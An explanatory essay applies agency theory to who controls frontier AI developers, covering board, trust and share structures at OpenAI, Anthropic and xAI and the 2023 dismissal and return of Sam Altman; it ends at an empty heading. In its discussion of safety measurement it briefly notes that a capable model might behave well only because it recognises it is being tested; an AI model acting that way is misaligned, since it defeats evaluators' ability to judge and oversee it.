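# Managerial entrenchment and agency theory applied to frontier AI developers

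## Who formally controls a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. Each answers to a board of directors, which appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. In most companies, the shareholders have the right to choose the directors. At OpenAI and Anthropic, much of that right belongs to a mission body, meaning a nonprofit board, foundation or trust with legal powers to protect the company's stated purpose.

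Someone with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to use it effectively. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors who had voted against him were on their way out. Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of gap between legal rights and actual power for nearly a century, mostly in companies that sell ordinary products.

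### Principals, agents and agency costs

A principal is a party on whose behalf someone else, the agent, makes decisions. The agent has their own interests and information. For example, when the owner of a hardware shop hires a manager to run it, the owner is the principal and the manager is the agent. The manager would like shorter hours and knows better than the owner how hard he works.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard account of what this arrangement costs in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances of good conduct (bonding), and the loss that remains because the agent's choices still differ from those that would serve the principal best. In the shop, the accountant the owner pays to check the till is a monitoring cost, the manager's insurance against missing stock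 is a bonding cost, and any loss from opening late on Mondays belongs to the third part.

Jensen and Meckling start with a founder who owns all of a firm and runs it. If he spends $100,000 on an office he does not need, he is $100,000 poorer. If he first sells 90 per cent of the shares and stays on as manager, the same office costs him only $10,000, and he still has full use of it. In general, a manager who owns a fraction α of a firm bears only αC of any cost C, so he will spend whenever the benefit to him exceeds αC. Buyers of the shares can foresee this behaviour and will pay less for them, so the founder bears the expected loss when he sells. He therefore has his own reasons to accept auditors, contracts and an independent board. This conclusion assumes that buyers can judge what they are buying, which is a stronger assumption for a company developing a new technology than for a hardware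 shop.

The owner matters in the theory because they hold the residual claim, the right to what is left after all other claims on a firm are paid. The retired builder keeps whatever remains after the shop pays its wages, rent, suppliers and taxes. The holder of this claim has a motive to supervise because they gain from good management and lose from bad.

Controlling a manager takes knowledge as well as motive. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds that right. The shop's owner has formal authority over every purchase because no order is valid without her signature. The manager has real authority if she signs whatever he puts in front of her because only he knows which tools sell. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole developed the distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), where real authority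 depends largely on who has the information. In their model, a badly informed superior keeps the right to refuse a subordinate's proposal but seldom uses it, because accepting is often her best choice if their interests are close enough.

A manager is entrenched when he is harder to remove than his performance justifies. For example, a shop manager might keep his job through years of falling sales because suppliers give credit only to him.

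In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means classed 44 per cent of the 200 largest American non-financial companies as under management control, because no shareholder held enough shares to direct the company. Thousands of small shareholders had the votes, but hardly any of them had reason to spend money learning how to use those votes. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership from control. At AI developers, by contrast, founders and their lawyers have generally written the separation into the company's charter before the public could buy shares.

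### The legal forms

An ordinary technology start-up, a useful baseline for comparison, gets its early money from venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies and expect many of them to fail. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which these investors take board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. Together they often hold most of the votes. Through the board they can then hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and pay, and press for a sale of the company. Founders can end up with very little. At NetScaler, one of the paper's examples, the venture firm Sequoia eventually held 60 per cent and the founder 3 per cent.

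Developers that worry publicly about the dangers of AI have looked for ways around that bargain. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that they do so because American corporate law expects directors to put shareholders' financial returns first when safety and profit conflict. This is especially true in Delaware, where most large companies are incorporated. Courts give directors a good deal of latitude, but pay, custom and the threat of replacement all push them towards profit.

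A nonprofit parent has no shareholders who can vote out its directors or sue them, and its board commonly chooses its own successors. It may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to private individuals. It can still control a subsidiary that sells shares to raise capital. Foundations own businesses in this way in parts of Europe, especially Denmark, but American tax rules discourage the practice. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm, which since October 2025 has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation.

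A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic has this form. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that the form achieves much by itself, because it relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure. It does not change who chooses the directors. Who can dismiss a chief executive therefore depends more on the rights attached to the shares than on whether the company is a public benefit corporation.

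A purpose trust changes those rights. It holds property to advance an aim, rather than for named people such as a settlor's grandchildren, and its trustees must act for that aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share of a special class that entitles the trustees to elect a majority of the company's directors but gives them no dividends or other economic rights.

Founders benefit from super-voting shares, which carry several votes each, commonly ten, while the shares sold to the public carry one. If a founder owns a fraction s of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has 10s / (10s + 1 − s) of the votes. This exceeds one half when s exceeds one eleventh, so a founder with a little over 9 per cent of the shares can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

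Companies with unequal classes of shares have become more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of the companies that first sold shares to the American public in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10 per cent over the preceding four and a half decades. Among technology companies, the figure was 15 out of 31.

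The share sale by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was the largest in history up to that point, and it shows how little control a founder can give up when selling shares to the public. SpaceX acquired Musk's AI developer xAI in 2026 and then raised $75 billion from the public, according to TPR's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Musk held 85.1 per cent of the votes before the sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it gave to regulators, projected that he would hold about 82.4 per cent afterwards.

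Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company, Founder LLC, which holds one share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. The share has no economic rights, and Anthropic cannot dilute its vote by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg notes that the founders could give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and still direct that vote.

### Formal control in late 2026

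A company's board usually decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who wants a different one relies on the power to replace the board, Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance specialist at Harvard Law School, told Reuters (Wang and Binnie 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). SpaceX told investors in its draft prospectus of April 2026 that only holders of its ten-vote Class B shares could remove Musk as chief executive or chair, a provision Bebchuk called "not common". Musk holds about 94 per cent of that class, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*.

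In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected to another provision, which lets Class B holders elect 51 per cent of the directors as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk's hold on the board therefore does not depend on his total number of votes.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the trust elects four of Anthropic's directors. Founder LLC and the ordinary shareholders elect the other three, who include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. Economic ownership is spread more widely. Each founder owns about 3.2 per cent of the Class A shares after the public offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon and Google each have holdings worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic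 opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Developer | Who elects directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who holds the economic stake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director | The board, under the usual rule; the Foundation can replace the board | The Foundation, 26%; investors and staff, the rest | Stokel-Walker |
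| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, four of seven; Founder LLC (50.1% of votes) and Class A shareholders, three | The board, under the usual rule; the trust can replace four of its seven members | Founders, staff, Amazon, Google and other investors, including the public since November 2026; the trust has none | Lichtenberg; The Straits Times; The Tech Portal |
| Google DeepMind (a division of Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders, with super-voting shares in the founders' hands | Alphabet's management, for the head of the division; Alphabet's board, for Alphabet's own chief executive | Alphabet's shareholders | Mint; Wang and Binnie |
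| Meta | Meta's shareholders, with super-voting shares in Mark Zuckerberg's hands | The board, under the usual rule; Zuckerberg can use his votes to change the board | Meta's shareholders, Zuckerberg among them | Mint; Wang and Binnie |
| xAI (within SpaceX) | Class B shareholders, in practice Musk, a majority; all shareholders together, the rest | Class B shareholders, in practice Musk, under the April 2026 draft | Musk, earlier investors and, since June 2026, the public | SpaceX; CII; Wang and Binnie |

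Under the usual rule, neither mission body can dismiss a chief executive directly. Anthropic's trustees, if they wanted a new chief executive, would have to persuade the four directors they elect or replace them with people who agreed. Those four are a bare majority of the seven-member board, so one dissenter among them would save the chief executive if the Amodeis and the third shareholder-elected director voted together to keep him. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the whole board of the commercial company, but many of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so to a considerable extent they would be replacing themselves.

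Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, so a senior manager helps to propose some of the people who supervise management.

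The mission bodies also fit poorly into agency theory, which expects the supervisor to hold a residual claim. Anthropic's trustees hold none in that capacity. By design, they gain nothing when the share price rises, but they also lose nothing if their supervision is lax. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake does give it a financial motive to monitor the company, specifically its profits. If the ultimate principal is humanity, as both companies' missions suggest, then the trustees and foundation directors are themselves agents of a principal that cannot attend meetings or sue.

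Public shareholders have the residual claim but little power. Anthropic warned buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Shareholders who cannot win a vote can normally still sue or sell their shares, but SpaceX limits the right to sue. Mint reports that its investors need a combined 3 per cent of the stock to bring some kinds of claim, and that an arbitration clause prevents them from joining in a class action.

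Legal rights of this kind settle who may sign a dismissal. Six views compete over who prevails when someone tries, or over who ought to:

- Mission boards are weak supervisors, because their members work part-time, depend on management for information and have little of their own at stake.
- Executives make themselves costly to remove, by steering the company into commitments and relationships that would be worth less under anyone else.
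- Power lies with staff who can leave, since a developer that loses its researchers all at once may have little left to control.
- Suppliers of money and computing power decide, because no developer can train its next model without them.
- A well-built trust or foundation can hold its ground, given secure legal powers, independent members and information of its own.
- Founder control protects the mission, because founders whom investors cannot outvote are free to turn down profitable but dangerous work.

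## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman and brought him back between Friday 17 and Wednesday 22 November 2023. At the time, a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed the whole organisation, including the commercial subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested. The nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors without equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

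On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). If any one of the four had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three. For at least a year, Sutskever had considered removing Altman. He testified in 2025 that this was not feasible until several directors had left and the remaining majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

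### From 17 to 22 November

The board announced its decision on the Friday in a statement that said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The statement gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day, and three more people followed him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft at first seemed to accept the change, saying that it remained committed to "Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

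Over the weekend the directors considered merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board about a proposal for the two companies to merge and for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever opposed the merger, but his colleagues were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled that Toner supported it most. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles, though he could not say what they were.

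Sutskever also described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right but did not think OpenAI was in them.

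Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, meanwhile, was trying to rehire Altman. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and issued a statement standing by the dismissal. Field describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Murati told him that the directors were convinced of their decision and had explained their reasons to her. Altman offered to walk away if that would help. He also told her that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected a compromise that D'Angelo was trying to arrange, and that it was time to prepare a "plan b".

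By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had a plan to put Altman and Brockman in charge of a new subsidiary, and Nadella had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work there. In a letter to the board, OpenAI's staff threatened to accept that offer unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, by press counts at the time, eventually signed, with Murati first among them. Sutskever also signed, four days after he had signed the dismissal.

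Employees also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, OpenAI had been preparing a sale in which investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital would buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

The news item *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear, the board's new chief executive, also pressured the directors by threatening to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. OpenAI announced the agreement late that evening in California, when it was already 22 November on the east coast.

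### The terms of the return

Altman testified in 2026 that he had been willing to return only if the old board left and its replacement was "stable" and "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He got most of that, as Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats and only D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. OpenAI confirmed these terms on 29 November and added that the new board would oversee an independent review of the events and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

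Microsoft also influenced the choice of directors. Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the board that would serve after Altman's return. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that they vetoed at least two and that one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described this input as suggestions, and Microsoft had no legal right to appoint directors.

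| Party | Legal right | What it could threaten | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four directors | To dismiss the chief executive and to choose new directors | To keep Altman out whatever the damage, or to merge OpenAI with Anthropic | The dismissal itself, and three of their four seats |
| Altman | One vote in six until the dismissal, none after it | To go to Microsoft and take the staff with him | His seat on the board, until March 2024; his demand that the whole old board go |
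| Staff | To resign; they had no vote on directors | To leave together | Their demand that every director resign, since D'Angelo stayed |
| Microsoft | Contractual rights as investor and partner; no seat and no vote | To employ Altman and everyone who followed him | The chance to absorb the staff; it accepted an observer in place of a voting director |
| Other investors | A claim on the subsidiary's profits; no vote on the nonprofit's directors | To sue, or to withhold money | Little that is publicly known; they gained no seat |

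Journalists reported during the crisis that some of the other investors were considering suing the directors. That threat was weaker than it would have been at an ordinary company, because a nonprofit has no shareholders who can sue its directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert in 2026, said that a nonprofit's board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Investors could still refuse to put in more money, including the money to buy employees' shares.

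### Later evidence

The new board gave the review to the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had described their reasons accurately, had acted within their "broad discretion", and had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that they had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or hearing Altman's side. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board then expressed full confidence in Altman, returned him to his board seat and added three new directors.

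OpenAI never released the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), so outsiders cannot compare the summary with the evidence behind it. The two directors who oversaw the work, Taylor and Summers, gained their seats through the settlement. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed from the investigation to judge it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, complained in court that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him.

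More detail emerged through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, accused them of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given $38 million. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. He confirmed that he had written the three independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

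Sutskever's answers also showed how little checking had gone into the memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had accepted her account of why Altman had left his earlier job at the start-up investor Y Combinator without asking the colleague who had told her. The memo named several people the directors might question, but he knew of no discussion about questioning them. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

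The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Jurors watched recorded depositions from Murati, Toner and McCauley, and heard Sutskever, Nadella and Altman in person. According to Fortune (2026), Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and testified that there was "no one single cause". McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Altman refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown of trust.

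All of these witnesses had something to protect. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Altman was defending his position, and Murati and Sutskever had both founded rival companies. Sutskever also owned a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, so criticizing Altman could have cost Sutskever a lot of money, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible.

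The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle who was right about Altman's dismissal, because neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether he had misled his board. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the claim against Microsoft was also dismissed. Musk said he would appeal. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding on timing, which is a question of fact and therefore hard to overturn.

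### Whether safety was a motive

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Murati's testimony partly supports this, since she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

Yet one of Murati's examples concerned safety. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined as general counsel, found that his account differed from Altman's, and sent the model through the review to be safe. Her account carries more weight than Sutskever's because she spoke to both men and he relied on her for his.

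McCauley connected the loss of trust to safety more directly. She testified that she had growing doubts about the board's oversight of the commercial business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct did not help any grand goal, including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. During the weekend itself, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". She was relaying her understanding of their view in the middle of a negotiation, so the message is better evidence of what Altman heard than of what the directors thought.

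The directors probably dismissed Altman because they believed they could not supervise the development of a dangerous technology through someone whose reports they did not trust. They do not seem to have acted over a particular dangerous product. WilmerHale's finding of a "loss of trust" is compatible with this explanation, since a loss of trust can be the immediate cause of a dismissal and still matter to the directors mainly because of safety.

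### Whether the board could have won by explaining itself

Several people whose support the board needed said they lacked an explanation. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to disclose, and Shear wanted evidence. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and she told the court that people could not trust the directors' process. The staff made a similar complaint in their letter. Microsoft's statement on the Friday suggests that the company might briefly have worked with a new chief executive.

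Murati's conduct is the best evidence on the other side. She had supplied much of the material in the memo and had heard the directors' reasons, yet she still wanted Altman back. According to Toner, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, and she did not see that her own support would legitimise it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said that Murati never told her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal.

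Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati as its main source while she was running the company, and Altman's supporters could have pointed out that Sutskever had checked little of it. Sutskever blamed the haste on his colleagues' inexperience and added that they had received poor legal advice. He testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

The board would probably have had a better chance of making the dismissal last if it had moved more slowly, conducting interviews, giving Altman a hearing and securing a public commitment from Murati first. An explanation alone, offered on the Saturday or Sunday, seems less likely to have worked. By then many employees were worried that OpenAI might not survive, and proof that Altman had misled his directors would not have eased that worry.

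### How many of the signatories would have left

The number of employees who signed the threat to resign is a poor guide to how many would have gone to Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (Business Insider, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, 2026). Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Both wanted to keep OpenAI together, and neither explanation amounts to a plan to leave.

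Employees were also under pressure to sign. Hundreds were posting hearts online in support of Altman, and as the list of signatures grew, a missing name would have stood out. The pending share sale gave employees another reason to want him back, but it could equally have been a reason to stay at OpenAI, where their shares were. Sutskever denied under oath that he had worried that weekend about losing his equity.

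Still, the threat was credible. Brockman, Pachocki and two other researchers had resigned before the letter was written, and Nadella's offer removed much of the risk for those who might follow. Murati thought that staff might leave for different companies rather than move together. On the Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement to unite the team, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk). Altman later told employees that "we didn't lose a single employee". By then the people who had resigned were back, and the board had given way before the other signatories had to decide whether to leave.

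## The view that mission boards are weak supervisors

A mission board can lose control of a company without anyone plotting against it. Its members usually have other jobs, and they learn about the company mainly from the executives they supervise. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) treats this as a principal-agent problem, because the executives know more about the risks and may tell the directors only what the directors want to hear. If this is why mission boards lose control, they lose it gradually, by approving proposals they don't know enough to judge.

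### How an uninformed board gives up control

Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how a superior can lose control even when no one lies to her. A board and a chief executive must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Some are so harmful that someone who knew nothing about the projects would rather do nothing than pick at random. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the executive with probability e.

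If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best. Otherwise it accepts whatever an informed executive proposes, because in the basic model his favourite project is always worth something to the board. If the board is informed with probability E and the executive with probability e, the executive decides in a fraction (1 − E)e of cases. When E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, he decides in 72 per cent of cases and the board in 20 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

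The table compares that case with two others. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Situation | E | e | Board decides | Executive decides | Nobody is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time board, familiar commercial decision | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Better-informed board, same decision | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Part-time board, risks of a new AI model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20% | 24% | 56% |

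The board loses more when its aims differ more from the executive's. Let B be the value to the board of its favourite project, and α the share of that value it can expect from the executive's favourite. Before subtracting the burden of its own effort, the board can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB. With the first row's probabilities and an α of 0.5, this is 56 per cent of B.

The same formula shows why a trusting board checks less. A small increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B per unit to the board. If e is 0.9, this is 0.55B when α is 0.5, but only 0.19B when α is 0.9. Directors who believe the chief executive shares their aims have about a third as much to gain from checking his work, and if they are wrong about him, they will find out late.

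Closer supervision also gives an executive less reason to investigate projects, because he expects the board to overrule him more often. As a result, e tends to fall as E rises. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior may benefit from having more subordinates than she can properly watch, since this assures them that she will not interfere too often. A board that leaves its executives alone is therefore not necessarily negligent.

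Urgency makes checking less worthwhile. In another version of the model, a product earns money only until a better one replaces it after T months, and it can't be sold while the board is checking it. Suppose the board has a probability h of learning the truth in its first month of checking. Ignoring interest, it should approve the product immediately if α/(1 − α) is at least hT. With α at 0.5 and h at 0.1, the board should do some checking if the product will last 24 months, because hT is 2.4 and α/(1 − α) is 1. If the product will last six months, hT is 0.6 and the board should approve it without checking. Frontier developers often replace their leading models within months.

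Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if one of the possible projects would seriously harm the board, and the executive can prove facts about the projects, an uninformed board can refuse to approve a proposal until the executive proves that it is not the harmful one. For example, if a release has a 95 per cent chance of bringing the mission a gain of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of L, the board should reject an unexplained proposal whenever L is more than 19. This approach requires evidence that directors can verify, which is often hard to get about the safety of AI models.

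### Why effort follows revenue

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication, which the tests do not capture.

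In the simplest version of their model, an agent divides his attention between tasks he finds equally tiring. He is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and he does not mind how he divides it. If the employer offers him a bonus for one task, he will put all his time into it. If the other task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the agent does not mind risk. In this model, an executive with a bonus for revenue and none for safety would spend the whole week on revenue, while one with a fixed salary would be willing to divide the week as the board asked.

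Safety is much harder to measure than revenue, which comes as a number every month. Schuett gives several reasons for this. Developers may not test for a particular dangerous capability, and laboratory tests may not predict how a model behaves in the real world. The people who build a model often test it themselves, and they have reasons to want it released. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

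Altman's position before his dismissal does not fit easily with a theory about bonuses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that he had told the US Senate that he owned no part of OpenAI, which put him closer than most technology executives to the fixed salary that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. But his staff held shares, and he needed investors' money to train the next model, so the people he depended on could still give him a reason to pursue revenue.

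Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies that do not rely on measuring the difficult task. An employer can restrict what the agent may do, since rules can take the place of rewards. It can also give the measurable work to one person and the rest to another, whose pay is steadier. An AI developer could apply both by requiring someone whose pay does not depend on sales to approve every release.

### What a nonprofit board lacks

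Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) explains nonprofits as a response to services whose quality is hard for the people paying to judge. Someone who gives money for famine relief, for example, seldom sees whether the food arrives. An owner could keep the money, but the people who control a nonprofit cannot, so they have less to gain from cheating the donor.

Fama and Jensen (1983) studied how organisations protect people who bear the consequences of decisions they do not make. They argued that large companies, partnerships and nonprofits all have one group propose and carry out decisions and another approve and monitor them. According to a summary on the blog *nobel fever* (2013), they explained that nonprofits have no residual claimants because donors would not want their gifts to go to an owner.

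A nonprofit has no owners who can take its profits, which reassures donors but also removes the people with the most to gain from catching a bad manager. If an ordinary company is badly run, its share price may fall far enough for an outsider to buy a majority of the votes, replace the management and profit from the recovery. Nobody can do this to a nonprofit, because it has no shares. Its directors also choose their own successors, so weak supervision can continue for years. Donors can stop giving, but this threat put little pressure on OpenAI by 2023, when most of its money came from investors.

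Nonprofit directors also have few effective penalties short of dismissal. A pay cut means little to a chief executive without shares, and directors can refuse a particular decision only if they hear about it in time. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who loses c by reversing a subordinate's decision, and who therefore steps in only when the decision would do more damage than that. For a board that dismisses the chief executive of an AI developer, c is very large. A board with no less disruptive penalty may put up with a series of smaller deceptions, none of which seems worth a crisis.

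Studies of companies owned by foundations count against the strongest form of this argument. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these companies generally perform about as well financially as comparable firms, often with somewhat less risk. The evidence on their social performance is thinner but similar. Their boards, too, choose their own successors and answer to no shareholders, so these features alone do not make supervision fail. It may matter that many of the companies sell established products, such as beer, whose quality outsiders can judge.

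### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

Helen Toner gave her most detailed public account of the board's complaints in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Her third complaint was that he gave the board inaccurate information on several occasions about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

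Taylor, the new chair, replied for OpenAI. He said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and he cited WilmerHale's finding about product safety. In an article for *The Economist* the same month, Taylor and Larry Summers rejected the claims that Toner and McCauley had made in the magazine and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and said he had discussed release plans with the board. OpenAI had earlier said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not stand to gain from it.

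The release of ChatGPT fits the theory well even if Altman's explanation is true. An executive who expects little from a release has no reason to raise it with part-time directors, who may learn about the company's most important product from strangers. The complaint about safety processes is more serious, because a board that receives false information about safeguards cannot supervise them. Murati's testimony about the deployment safety board supports the complaint only indirectly, since she described what Altman had told her, not what he had told the directors. Taylor and Summers had good access to Altman, but only after the dismissal, when he had strong reason to be open with a new board.

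Aghion and Tirole's model also predicts when an executive will keep quiet. He gains from helping the board learn more only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of his desired benefit that he can expect if an informed board makes the choice, and e is the probability that he knows the answer himself. An executive who is 90 per cent likely to know the answer will volunteer information only if he expects an informed board to give him more than 90 per cent of what he wants. He therefore has more reason to keep quiet as he becomes better informed, and as his interests diverge from the board's.

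Schuett proposes an internal audit team to deal with this problem. Its members would work inside the company but report directly to the board, telling directors how far to trust management's claims. They could examine how the company chooses its safety tests, sit in on discussions of the results and receive complaints from staff. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture such a team, and concedes that nobody can say what it would have changed at OpenAI in 2023. It would at least have given the directors a source besides Sutskever's memo.

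### Proposals to record who can refuse a release

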